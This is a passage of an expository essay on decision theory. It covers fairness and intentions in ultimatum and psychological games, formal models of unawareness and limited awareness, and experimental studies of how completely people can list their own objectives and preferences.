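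A defender could count "8–2 when 5–5 was available" as a separate outcome, but as with the plate of cake, this alone would fit any pattern of refusals. A theory of intentions has to explain why one alternative makes the offer worse and another makes it better. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a measure of kindness, developed by Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, that tries to do this. We take the amount the proposer expects the responder to get and subtract the average of the most and the least the proposer could have given. If the proposer expects the responder to accept, the results are:

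| Alternative to 8–2 | Kindness of offering 8–2 | Responders who refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 27% |
| None | 2 − 2 = 0 | 18% |
| 10–0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 9% |

Responders then maximise their own money plus a term that is positive when they return kindness for kindness or unkindness for unkindness. This explains why people accept 8–2 more readily when the alternative was 10–0 than when it was 5–5. But by this measure the offer is least kind when the alternative was 2–8, and people refused it more often when the alternative was 5–5. Perhaps they didn't blame the proposer for declining to take the smaller share. Kindness also can't explain why 18 percent refused when the proposer had no choice, although envy can. *On the Nature of Fair Behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, therefore favours models that include both intentions and a concern for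 how the money is divided.

### Utilities that depend on beliefs

The kindness measure depends on what the proposer expected, which is not part of the game form. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed how to analyse what they called psychological games, in which utilities depend on the players' beliefs as well as their actions. Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) used their framework to model people who help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind.

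Rabin argues that changing the payoffs in an ordinary table can't produce the same results. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers opera and the other prefers boxing. They might both go to the boxing and be content there. Or the opera lover might go to the opera and the boxing fan to the boxing, each believing that the other is deliberately spoiling the evening. If the stakes are small enough, spite can make this an equilibrium too. The boxing fan goes to the boxing in both cases, but the opera lover strictly prefers boxing in the first and opera in the second. No utility function that depends only on where the two people go can represent both preferences.

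Rabin mentions a reply by Van Kolpin, who suggested treating a player's choice of beliefs as part of the player's strategy, so that conventional game theory still applies. This seems to be the same move as adding regret or the menu to an outcome, so a utility function can still cover this kind of fairness if its outcomes include what the players believed. But these beliefs are partly about what the players will do, so we can't always assign the utilities before working out how the game will go.

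### When there are several equilibria

The two LessWrong posts from 2018 start from games in which several outcomes are possible and maximising utility doesn't seem to choose between them. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A game can have several equilibria, so the players' utility functions don't determine what they will do.
2. The players have to do something, and in practice people settle such games with values such as fairness.
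3. If those values settle the game, the utility functions did not yet include them.
4. We can add them, but this creates a new game, which may also have several equilibria.

A commenter suggested that the problem might be an endless stack of further values above any utility function. The writer replied that the stack was the solution, because it lets agents keep acting.

The ultimatum game is not the best example of the first step, because the usual theory gives a definite prediction for players who care only about money. But the fourth step is right about some games. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a traveller who feels guilty if she tips a taxi driver less than he expects. Suppose each pound of shortfall feels as bad to her as losing £2. If the driver expects £5, tipping £4 saves her £1 but makes her feel guilt as bad as losing £2, so she tips £5. If he expected £3, she would tip £3.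 If she cared only about money, the only equilibrium would be no tip, but with guilt included, any tip she can afford is an equilibrium, provided the driver expects it.

Rabin's theory does something similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the players get 80p each if both cooperate and 20p each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets £1.20 and leaves the other with nothing. Rabin takes a player's utility to be

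own money + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness).

On his scale, cooperating in this game has a kindness of ½ and defecting has a kindness of −½. If we measure utility in pounds, your utilities are:

| | You cooperate | You defect |
|---|---|---|
| The other cooperates, expecting you to cooperate | 0.80 + ½ × 1½ = 1.55 | 1.20 + ½ × ½ = 1.45 |
| The other defects, expecting you to defect | 0 − ½ × 1½ = −0.75 | 0.20 − ½ × ½ = −0.05 |

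Cooperating is best if you both expect cooperation, and defecting is best if you both expect defection. Players who cared only about money would always defect, so including fairness turns a game with one equilibrium into a game with two. If all the sums were ten times larger, defecting would be better in both rows.

A game can still have a definite solution after fairness is included in its payoffs. In the ultimatum game with Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, the proposer has a single best offer if their own β isn't exactly 0.5 and they know the responder's α. So whether the regress stops depends on the values we add.

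The third step seems weaker. Two drivers who meet on a wide, unmarked road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they crash. Each driver wants only to avoid a crash, so their utility functions leave nothing out, but the game still has two equilibria. A driver who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other will keep left should keep left too. That choice depends on a belief about the other driver, and having more values would not help.

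The first commenter made a similar point about the ultimatum game, saying that it is difficult because each player's strategy depends on the other's, with no obvious way to stop the recursion. On this view, the fault lies in the theory of equilibrium selection, which is supposed to explain why players reach one equilibrium rather than another. The writer replied that people don't have to complete the recursion, since "you can literally just do something", and that it would be silly to call this irrational when the supposedly rational calculation never ends. Another commenter thought that the result also depends on players' ability to model each other, which we don't usually count as one of their values. The writer answered that other values matter exactly where players can't model each other.

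This answer correctly identifies a gap, but fairness can fill it without being something the players want. Suppose our couple went to the opera last week. Both may expect to go to the boxing tonight because it is the boxing fan's turn, even if neither attaches any utility to taking turns. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Fairness then affects what the couple do by shaping what they expect of each other, and it need not be included in their utility functions.

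### Fairness as a value and fairness as a tactic

In a follow-up on 21 July 2018, the writer accepted that valuing fairness because you want everyone to get something differs from being fair for tactical reasons. But the writer doubted that decision making can be divided in a principled way into a utility function and a theory of how to act on it.

The example was two people dividing the profit from a joint project. Each thinks they did more of the work and deserves 60 percent. The claims add up to 120 percent, so they can't both have what they think is fair. The writer suggests that they act partly at random, in such a way that they fail to agree 20 percent of the time and then get nothing. Here is one way this could work:

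| Probability | You get | Your partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 40 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

Each of you expects 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 40 percent of the profit. If you had given way, you would also have got 40 percent, and your partner would have got 60. Accepting the risk of failure therefore lowers your partner's expected share by 20 percentage points and gains you nothing directly.

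One way to avoid rewarding people who have an inflated view of what they deserve is to let each person expect only the share that the other thinks they deserve. If your partner now claimed 80 percent, they would still expect 40, because you think they deserve 40. You would expect only 20, so their exaggeration would hurt you without benefiting them. The writer calls this "meta-fairness" and argues that it differs less from the original belief in a 60–40 split than it appears to.

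Rabin points out that proposers in the ultimatum game may make fair offers because they prefer to be fair or because they fear a refusal. We can often tell these motives apart by removing the other person's ability to refuse, as in a dictator game. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a classroom exercise, uses dictator games as controls for this reason. In dictator experiments by James Andreoni and John Miller, reported in Fehr and Schmidt's survey, about 30 percent of people gave amounts that equalised the money, while almost half gave nothing significant. Fairness seems to be part of what the first group wants. The others might still make generous offers in an ultimatum game, but for strategic reasons.

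The same test applies to the joint project. Suppose your partner settled on their claim long ago and nobody will ever learn how you responded. Holding out would then have no tactical purpose. If you would still rather risk failure than let your partner have 60, you dislike seeing people profit from inflated claims, and that dislike belongs in your utility function.

The writer had a further reason for thinking that utility functions can't easily represent the tactical kind of fairness. To say that nobody can exploit you, we have to compare how much money is taken by partners who want different things, and a utility function for a single meeting doesn't do this. But we can treat your general policy as the act and the partners you might meet as the states. If people learn that you give way to any claim, they may start claiming 80 percent, leaving you 20. If they learn that you hold out, they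 gain nothing by claiming more than 60, and you can expect 40. Someone who cares only about money could therefore have a good reason to hold out.

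## What it is for a consideration not to occur to an agent

A driver deciding which side of the road to keep to, or a partner deciding whether to hold out for 60 percent, at least has the relevant possibilities in view. Many decisions aren't like that. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give a stylised version of a decision that Australians faced in the 1920s. A conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests wants to eradicate the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release an imported moth that may eat it, or she can keep paying people to uproot it by hand. Here is her decision table, with some utilities added:

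| | Moth eats the cactus | Moth doesn't eat the cactus |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | cactus eradicated (10) | cactus thriving, resources wasted (−2) |
| Keep uprooting | cactus thriving (0) | cactus thriving (0) |

If she thinks there is a 0.75 chance that the moth will eat the cactus, releasing it has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 2 = 7, so she releases it. But she has never asked whether the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Suppose she would give this a probability of 0.2, whether or not the moth eats the cactus, and that a new pest would lower her utility by 40. If she considered this risk, the expected utility of releasing the moth would fall to −1, and she would keep uprooting the cactus. The real moth did eradicate the cactus, though other such introductions in Australia turned out badly.

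Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision she faces without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. The conservationist knows what moths and pests are, but the danger didn't cross her mind. For early industrialists, a global greenhouse effect was beyond the science of their time. Steele and Stefánsson call both cases limited awareness. They see no sharp line between lacking a concept and being absent-minded, and both have the same effect on a decision.

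Awareness in this sense belongs to a particular person at a particular time. Scientists had discovered the greenhouse effect by the end of the nineteenth century, but it played no part in Iceland's decision to build its first hydropower plant in 1904. The alternative was importing coal, so the Icelanders chose well from today's point of view. A utility function that gives weight to the climate would fit their choice but misrepresent their reasons.

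### Uncertainty, zero probability, forgetting and irrelevance

The conservationist is uncertain whether the moth will eat the cactus, but she has listed that possibility and given it a probability. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, extends a distinction drawn by the economist Frank Knight. Under risk, a decision maker can list all the relevant possibilities and assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, she can list them but has trouble assigning probabilities, as with the black and yellow balls in Ellsberg's urn. Under unawareness, she can't list them all.

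Giving a possibility a probability of zero is also different from never having thought of it, although in both cases the possibility adds nothing to the expected utility. If the conservationist were certain that the moth would not become a pest, she would give "it becomes a pest" a probability of 0 and "it doesn't" a probability of 1. If the question has never occurred to her, she has no probability for either. In *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) uses the term "symmetry" for the underlying property that anyone who is aware of a proposition is also aware of its negation. Knowledge isn't symmetric, since nobody can know both that it is raining and that it isn't.

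We can't tell the two cases apart by offering her a bet that pays out if the moth becomes a pest. Someone certain that it won't would pay nothing for the bet. But if she had never thought of the possibility, the offer would bring it to her attention, so her answer wouldn't reveal how she saw things before. Steele and Stefánsson accept this as a reasonable ground for scepticism about modelling unawareness at all.

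Forgetting sometimes leads to unawareness and sometimes only to uncertainty. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example of each. Someone who can't remember what they had for dinner last Monday is only uncertain, because they can still name some likely dishes and guess. Someone who goes to the shop and forgets to buy soap is unaware, because they aren't considering soap at all, although they would remember at once if the cashier mentioned it.

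On the other hand, you have to consider something to judge it irrelevant. Suppose the conservationist thinks that the moth has a 0.6 chance of eating the cactus in a drought and a 0.9 chance otherwise. Releasing it then has an expected utility of 5.2 in a drought and 8.8 without one, so she can sensibly ignore the weather forecast. If a failed release had a utility of −20 instead of −2, the figures would be −2 and 7, and she would want to see the forecast. But if the possibility of a new pest hasn't occurred to her, the damage it would do can't affect her choice, however great it would be.

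Schwarz treats overlooking a better option as a mistake, while Steele and Stefánsson are more interested in what a rational agent should do given her limited awareness. They point out that you can check whether your preferences are transitive, but you can't normally check whether your list of possibilities is missing something.

### What an agent can overlook

The conservationist overlooked a state in which the moth eats native plants, and so overlooked an outcome in which the cactus is gone but there is a new pest. She may also have overlooked options, such as a targeted chemical or a different insect.

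People can overlook their own values too. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's values as given, so they don't analyse this case. Suppose you are comparing two jobs and note that one is 300 miles away, but you think only about the cost of moving. It doesn't occur to you that you would hardly ever see your mother. You have listed the right outcome and could answer any factual question about it, but you have missed something that would have mattered a lot to you. This may be harder to notice than a missing option, because the decision table already has an entry for the outcome.

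In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways awareness can grow. You might be thinking of going to a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening, and expect the film to be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If you then realise that your enjoyment will depend on how difficult the language is, each of your four possibilities divides into an easy version and a difficult one, which is a refinement. If you realise instead that the film might be a drama, you add a possibility outside the original four, which is an expansion. The usual rule for learning from evidence covers neither change, because it applies only to propositions you have already entertained.

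The same discovery can be of either kind. If the conservationist had no view about whether the moth would become a pest, each of her old possibilities splits into one where it does and one where it doesn't. If she had implicitly assumed that it wouldn't, the moth becoming a pest is an additional possibility.

### Tea, cocaine or staying away

Sen's 1993 article describes another guest, who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays away if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, although tea is still available. Her choices break the contraction condition because, as Baccelli and Mongin explain, she learns something frightening about the acquaintance from the second offer.

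Bossert (2001), in *Choices, consequences, and rationality*, models choices like hers by treating each option as the set of outcomes it might lead to, without probabilities. Baccelli and Mongin spell out how this works for the guest, using four outcomes:

- *a*: tea at a place where nobody takes cocaine
- *b*: tea at a place where people take cocaine
- *c*: staying away
- *d*: taking cocaine

At first, accepting tea means choosing the set {*a*, *b*}, because the guest doesn't know which kind of place it is. After the offer of cocaine, accepting tea means choosing {*b*}. If she ranks {*a*, *b*} above {*c*}, and {*c*} above both {*b*} and {*d*}, her two choices follow from one ranking. Baccelli and Mongin say that the choices fix the order of the single outcomes as *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*, but we can't infer from either choice whether she would prefer *b* to *d*. They are right that the contraction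 condition holds only because the tea on the first menu no longer appears on the second.

In the model, the guest had *b* in mind from the start. She allowed for the possibility of cocaine and thought the tea was worth the risk, so the offer gave her new information about a possibility she had already considered. But she may never have considered that the acquaintance might take drugs. She knows what cocaine is, but she was only wondering whether she had time for tea. In that case, the offer both raised the possibility and confirmed it. Bossert's ranking would fit her choices equally well, but it would misdescribe what she was thinking when she accepted the tea.

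To find out which is true of her, we would need to raise the possibility without settling it. Suppose a friend asks beforehand whether the acquaintance might take drugs. If the guest has already allowed for this, we would expect her to go anyway. If she hasn't, she may change her mind. The test is imperfect because she might take the question as a hint that the friend knows something.

A clearer example is Steele and Stefánsson's moth case, in which the conservationist recognises the danger when she sees a moth land on a native plant. She presumably already knew that moths land on plants, so she learns almost nothing from the sight, but it leads her to add a possibility to her table.

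### Why an ordinary model leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, Ω, each of which settles every relevant question. An event is a set of states, so "there is a burglar" is the set of states in which there is one. The agent considers some states possible, and knows whatever is true in all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which she knows the event E, and ¬K(E) is the set of states in which she doesn't.

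*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example about Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. A dog in the house barks if a person breaks in, and a cat howls if another dog gets in. If Watson hears barking, he knows there is a human intruder, and if he hears howling, he knows there is a canine one. One night there is no intruder and he hears nothing. He fails to see what the silence means, so he still considers all three states possible (a human intruder, a canine intruder and no intruder). He doesn't know that there is a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he hasn't ruled out the state in which he would know it.

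This looks like unawareness, since someone who was merely uncertain could say "I don't know whether there is a burglar". But suppose we define unawareness as a lack of knowledge at every level, so that Watson doesn't know something, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on. Then on the silent night he is unaware of a human intruder but aware that he is unaware of one, which makes no sense.

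Dekel and colleagues therefore set out three conditions that any notion of unawareness should meet. U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, ⊆ means "is contained in", ∩ marks the overlap of two sets, and ∅ is the empty set.

- Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of E. KU(E) = ∅.
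- AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. U(E) ⊆ UU(E).

One example comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who was having a house built and failed to foresee that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wanted. He could have known that there was probably something he hadn't thought of, but not that he was unaware of a rule about driveways, because knowing that would have made him aware of it.

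The standard model also has a condition called Necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω. It requires the agent always to know what is true in every state, such as that there either is or isn't a burglar. Together, the four conditions rule out unawareness:

1. Suppose there is a state in which the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of the event U(E).
2. By Plausibility, applied to U(E), she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E). So the state is in ¬K¬KU(E).
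3. By KU introspection, KU(E) is empty, so ¬KU(E) is the whole of Ω. Step 2 therefore means that she doesn't know Ω.
4. By Necessitation, she knows Ω in every state. So there is no state in which she is unaware of E.

In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) keeps the single state space and revises Necessitation, arguing that an agent who is unaware of something violates the condition anyway. This is a fair reply to step 4, but Dekel and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't use Necessitation. It requires only that someone who is aware of a thing knows obvious truths about it. "There is a burglar or there isn't" and "the moth will become a pest or it won't" are both true in every state, so in a standard model they are the same event, Ω. By steps 1 to 3, an agent who is unaware of anything doesn't know Ω. She therefore can't be aware of anything else, and she knows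 nothing at all.

Plausibility fits absent-minded people less well than it fits people who lack a concept. The shopper who forgot the soap knows, in the ordinary sense, that there is none left at home. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern dealt with such cases in 1988 by giving the agent a list of what she is aware of in each state. She explicitly knows only what is on her list, and anything else she knows is implicit. Schipper complains that this is like Isaac Newton saying he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. Implicit knowledge sounds absurd for Newton, who lacked the concept, but it describes the shopper well.

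### Several state spaces

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the standard model's use of the same states for both the modeller's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. Someone who has never thought about pests shouldn't have in mind states that specify whether the moth becomes a pest.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, therefore use several state spaces, some of them richer than others. If the only questions are whether the moth eats the cactus and whether it becomes a pest, there are four spaces:

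| Questions the space covers | States |
|---|---|
| Both | eats and pest; eats and no pest; doesn't eat and pest; doesn't eat and no pest |
| Cactus only | eats; doesn't eat |
| Pest only | pest; no pest |
| Neither | a single state with no answers |

A projection maps each state in a richer space to the state in a poorer space that leaves out the extra answers. "Eats and pest" and "eats and no pest" both project to "eats".

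Suppose the true state is "eats and pest". The conservationist considers only "eats" and "doesn't eat" possible, and these come from the poorer cactus-only space. The event "the moth becomes a pest" contains every state, in any space, with a yes to the pest question, and its negation contains every state with a no. Her two states belong to neither. She therefore doesn't know that the moth will become a pest. She also doesn't know that she doesn't know it, because a statement about her knowledge of pests is true or false only in states that cover the pest question. The result separates her uncertainty about the cactus from her unawareness of the pest:

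| | Does she know it? | Does she know that she doesn't know it? |
|---|---|---|
| The moth will eat the cactus | No | Yes |
| The moth will become a pest | No | No |

The impossibility argument now fails at step 3. If E is "the moth becomes a pest", ¬KU(E) contains only the states that cover the pest question, rather than every state. The conservationist can therefore fail to know ¬KU(E) and still know whatever is true in all the spaces. She knows that the moth either will or won't eat the cactus, but not that it either will or won't become a pest. Heifetz and colleagues prove that their model satisfies all three conditions and the requirement about obvious truths.

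The model also allows different people to overlook different things. Suppose a firm is worth 100. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower its value by 10, and a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by 10. Neither is aware of the possibility the other has in mind. If the buyer offers 100, the owner strictly prefers to sell because she thinks the firm is worth 90 or 100, and the buyer strictly prefers to buy because he thinks it is worth 100 or 110. Each thinks the other values it at exactly 100. It is common knowledge that both are willing to trade, and both strictly prefer to, which is impossible in a standard model where people know only truths.

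### The modeller's function and the agent's choice

A modeller can write a utility function over the richest space. With the earlier numbers, "cactus eradicated, no pest" has a utility of 10 and "cactus eradicated, new pest" has −30, so releasing the moth has an expected utility of −1. This function includes the consideration that the conservationist missed, and it may accurately represent what she would care about. But she chooses with her own table, in which releasing the moth scores 7.

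A defender could reply that her utility for "cactus eradicated" should already be an average over everything that might come with it, as in Jeffrey's theory. If the conservationist had valued "cactus eradicated" at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, and a failed release at −10 for the same reason, her own table would also have given −1. She would have kept uprooting without thinking about pests. But she would have needed a probability for something that had not occurred to her to work out that average. Without one, she could have arrived at the right numbers only by luck or through a general distrust of imported species.

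## How complete an agent's picture of its own values is

The conservationist overlooked something about moths, but people can also overlook things about themselves. In the earlier example of the job 300 miles away, it didn't occur to you that you would hardly ever see your mother. Decision analysts, who help people and firms work out what they want before they choose, have tried to measure how often people overlook such things.

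### Listing what you want

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies in which business students wrote down their objectives for a decision, meaning anything they wanted to achieve by it. The first study used a decision the students had already faced, which business school to attend. They had 19 blank lines to fill. They then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, including a school's location and its range of optional courses, and ticked the ones relevant to them. Next they marked each ticked item that matched something they had already written, and ranked the ten most important. The second study was similar, but the students ranked the items a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves.

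The third study was about summer internships, which the students were applying for at the time. They had a week to think, with a reminder partway through, and Bond and colleagues encouraged them to consult other people. The averages were:

| | Business school | Business school, ranked a week later | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked on the master list | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
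| Ticked and already written down | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ticked but missed at first | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In every study, the students had missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked, and many of the missed objectives were important. In the first study, 71 percent of students had missed at least one of their top five objectives, and 10 percent had missed the most important one. In the second, the figures were 79 and 35 percent. The internship students rated their objectives from 1 to 9 instead of ranking them. The objectives they had missed received an average rating of 6.8, compared with 7.4 for those they had written down.

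Laziness doesn't seem to explain the omissions. If it did, we might expect the students who wrote the least to miss the most, but Bond and colleagues found no such pattern in the first study. This is weak evidence, since a careless student might rush through both lists. However, the internship students had a week and a good reason to think carefully.

The counts depend on how finely the master list divides objectives. The internship list had separate entries for improving your CV, working at a respected company and becoming more attractive to future employers. If a better CV matters to you only because it helps you get a job, a utility function that values the job leaves nothing out by not mentioning the CV. Bond and colleagues chose not to separate means from ends, since the same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. We therefore can't conclude that the students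 had overlooked half of what they ultimately valued. Overlooking a means can still lead to a bad choice, although none of the studies tested whether the students made worse choices because of what they missed.

Keeney had found a similar gap in a real company. In 1995 he began helping the disk-drive maker Seagate set objectives for its new software business, and interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. He prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and let them revise their answers afterwards. Their combined list had 39 objectives, of which the average executive had named 14. The executives agreed that the full list described the company's objectives. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, because people can accept a colleague's objective for the company without having held it themselves.

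### What brings missing objectives to mind

In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney first asked students why they had missed so many of their objectives for buying a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about half said they had thought too narrowly, and 36 percent said they hadn't thought enough.

To check for narrow thinking, Bond and colleagues went back to the 2008 data and sorted the objectives into four categories. In the first study, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives from their best category, compared with the 1.84 expected if categories made no difference, and 0.58 from their worst, compared with an expected 1.36. But some of this difference would appear by chance, because each student's best and worst categories were picked after counting, so the figures probably exaggerate how narrowly the students thought.

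The largest of the new experiments tested ways of getting people to think again. After 295 students had listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, each received one of six requests:

| Request | Objectives added on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 |
| Warning that most people miss over half, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
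| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 |

Only a fifth of the students who reviewed their lists without the warning added anything, compared with more than 80 percent of those who received it. So finding nothing missing when you look over your own list is poor evidence that it is complete.

In another of the experiments, students who began with four sample objectives for choosing a business school missed an average of 10.8 of the objectives they ticked, compared with 7.9 for students who began with a blank page. The examples may have drawn their attention to similar objectives and away from others. Students who began with headings such as "personal costs" wrote more than those with a blank page, but they also missed 7.9. Headings seemed more useful on a second attempt. Twenty doctoral students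 choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 objectives unaided, then added 4.5 when they went through a set of headings.

These experiments found the same gap in new groups of people, but like the original studies, they don't show whether someone who reads "gives me pride from landing a prestigious internship" remembers wanting this or starts wanting it on the spot. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous, and that people who ticked extra items just to look thorough would be unlikely to have rated them so highly. They also included a made-up objective, mentoring other employees, in the ratings for the third 2008 study, and students gave it only 2.9. This is good evidence that the students weren't just being agreeable, but it doesn't rule out that they sincerely changed their minds about the items they ticked.

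The experiment with the warnings avoids part of this problem, because the students thought of the extra objectives before they saw any master list. They rated the extra objectives 7.23 on average and their original ones 7.28. But the warning had told almost all of them that the objectives people miss are as important as the ones they list, which may have influenced the ratings. A student who has to find nine more objectives may well invent some, and Bond and colleagues acknowledge that people can produce an objective by recalling it or by constructing it from more general knowledge.

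### Was the missing objective already in the utility function?

Suppose a student leaves "near my family" off her list of objectives for an internship, then ticks it and rates it 8 out of 9. A defender of utility theory might say that her utility function included her family all along and only her description of it was incomplete. This fits Schwarz's view that the function represents all of a person's motives, conscious or not. It also fits how people usually talk. If she had accepted an internship at the other end of the country and been miserable, we would say she had forgotten how much her family mattered to her, not that the preference began when she got homesick.

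For this to be right, she must already have had the desire she ticked. Her utility function must also specify how much pay she would give up to be near her family, and how this depends on the work, the city and everything else she cares about. We can't infer any of this from a rating of 8. If she also rates good pay at 8, she might give up £100 a month to be near her family, or £1,000. The studies are therefore much stronger evidence that she already cared about being near her family than that she already had a complete ranking of internships.

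Psychologists who study choice have often drawn a different conclusion. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes the view that people often construct their preferences when someone asks about them. Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two ways of asking that should give the same answer don't. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a 2006 collection that they edited, give choosing and pricing as an example. Suppose one bet offers an 80 percent chance of £10 and another offers a 10 percent chance of £80. Many people choose the first of two bets like these but put a higher price on the second. Suppose you do this, and your prices are £7 for the first bet and £10 for the second. Then:

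1. You value the second bet as much as £10.
2. You prefer £10 to £7.
3. You value £7 as much as the first bet.
4. You prefer the first bet to the second.

If these four preferences were transitive, you would prefer the second bet to itself, so no utility function over bets and money fits them all. We could treat "a bet I am pricing" and "a bet I am choosing" as different outcomes, but this only repeats the trick with the slices of cake. Slovic asks in what sense a preference exists if its direction depends on the method we use to find it.

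On this view, the student's utility function needn't have included her family before she read the list, because her feelings may not yet have amounted to a definite preference about internships. Her answer might have been different if she had just been thinking about her career. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision, then returned to their starting point, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the results also suggest that people have something fairly stable to return to.

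Preference reversals are also limited evidence about other choices. They show that two methods can disagree about a pair of bets worth roughly the same amount. They give no reason to doubt that the student would rather have £2,000 a month than £1,000 for the same internship, and her wish to be near her family might be just as settled. If she would have arrived at that wish however anyone asked her, it is hard to see what we gain by saying she constructed it.

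### Preferences that depend on what you have in mind

The economist and philosopher Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List offer an account that has something in common with both of these. In *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), they suggest that a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options are "motivationally salient", meaning roughly which ones the person is focusing on. Suppose you are choosing between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet:

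| What you are focusing on | What you prefer |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | The healthy cake |
| Sweetness only | The sweet cake |
| Health only | The healthy cake |
| Neither | No preference either way |

Your preference changes from row to row, but one ranking explains the whole table. It puts "healthy" above "sweet" and "sweet" above having neither property. Dietrich and List call this ranking a weighing relation. If *M* is the set of properties you are focusing on, you find one option at least as good as another if and only if its properties in *M* rank at least as high as the other's.

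They prove that a person's preferences have this structure if and only if two conditions hold. First, the person is indifferent between options that are alike in every property the person is focusing on. Second, if the person begins to focus on a further property that neither of two options has, the person's preference between them stays the same. The proof assumes that a person who can focus on either of two sets of properties can also focus on just the properties they share.

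An economist might prefer to explain the changes as responses to new information, as with the guest who hears about the cocaine. Dietrich and List proposed an alternative in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009), arguing that information can't explain every case, partly because people's preferences switch back and forth. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may avoid a bar because he knows that once he is inside, he will think about the attractions of wine and want to drink, even though he will learn nothing new about wine. The usual rule for learning from evidence also can't cover anything that had never occurred to a person.

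If we could choose the salient properties after seeing what someone did, this theory would explain almost anything. Dietrich and List therefore add testable assumptions. For example, if people can focus on at most three properties at a time, they can sort options into at most 2³ = 8 levels, since an option either has or lacks each property.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz complains that Dietrich and List don't explain what makes a property salient. If your coffee comes in a red cup and your tea in a blue one, we could predict your preference for coffee by saying that you were focusing only on the colour of the cups. To rule this out, we need an independent way to tell what you are focusing on. Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to decide whether salience is a matter of attention, emotion or simply awareness. The answer could matter for our student, who might be aware that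 an internship is far from her family but feel nothing about it. That is very different from never having thought about the distance.

Whether her utility function already included her family depends on which ranking we mean. Her weighing relation may have included it, but the preferences she had when she made her list did not. Dietrich and List point out that we could instead say her preferences never changed, provided they are about the options as she perceives them. A defender of utility theory can then give her a single, fixed utility function, with one value for "an internship" and a lower one for "an internship far from my family". Until she thinks about the distance, though, she will give the distant internship the higher value.

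The weighing relation may also have gaps. It has to rank two combinations of properties only if the person can have all of those properties in mind at once. If you could think about sweetness and about health but never about both together, the model would not determine whether "healthy" ranks above "sweet". The students in these studies ticked about 14 objectives each. If nobody can keep 14 objectives in mind at once, a student's weighing relation may not determine how to trade them all off, even if it includes each of them.

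### Attitudes to things you haven't thought about

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that people often have attitudes towards possibilities that have never occurred to them. Suppose you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing from the shower and wonder whether it is Bob or the landlord. Then the singer shouts something that reveals they are another tenant. You will be only mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks communal, but astonished if you are a close friend of both men, have stayed many times and have never heard of anyone else living there.

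You would react very differently in the two cases, even though you hadn't thought of another tenant in either. Mahtani's explanation is that you already had different attitudes to the possibility, because you were disposed to react in certain ways if it came up. In the same way, the student could have been disposed to mind living far from her family before she thought about it. This makes it more plausible that at least some of the missed objectives were already part of what people wanted.

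But attitudes to other things might be enough to explain the surprise. If you are sure that your friends tell you all their news, you will be astonished to find that they have a flatmate, even if you had no prior attitude to that particular possibility. Likewise, the student may have loved her family for years but formed a preference for an internship near them only when she read the list.

We also have to decide which dispositions count. Mahtani notes that being disposed to accept a bet on something, once it has been brought to your attention, is only one way of having a degree of belief in it. Similarly, the student's disposition to tick "near my family" may be a poor guide to whether she would take a lower salary for it. If the two dispositions conflict, we have another preference reversal, and we can't settle which is her real preference by appealing to dispositions.

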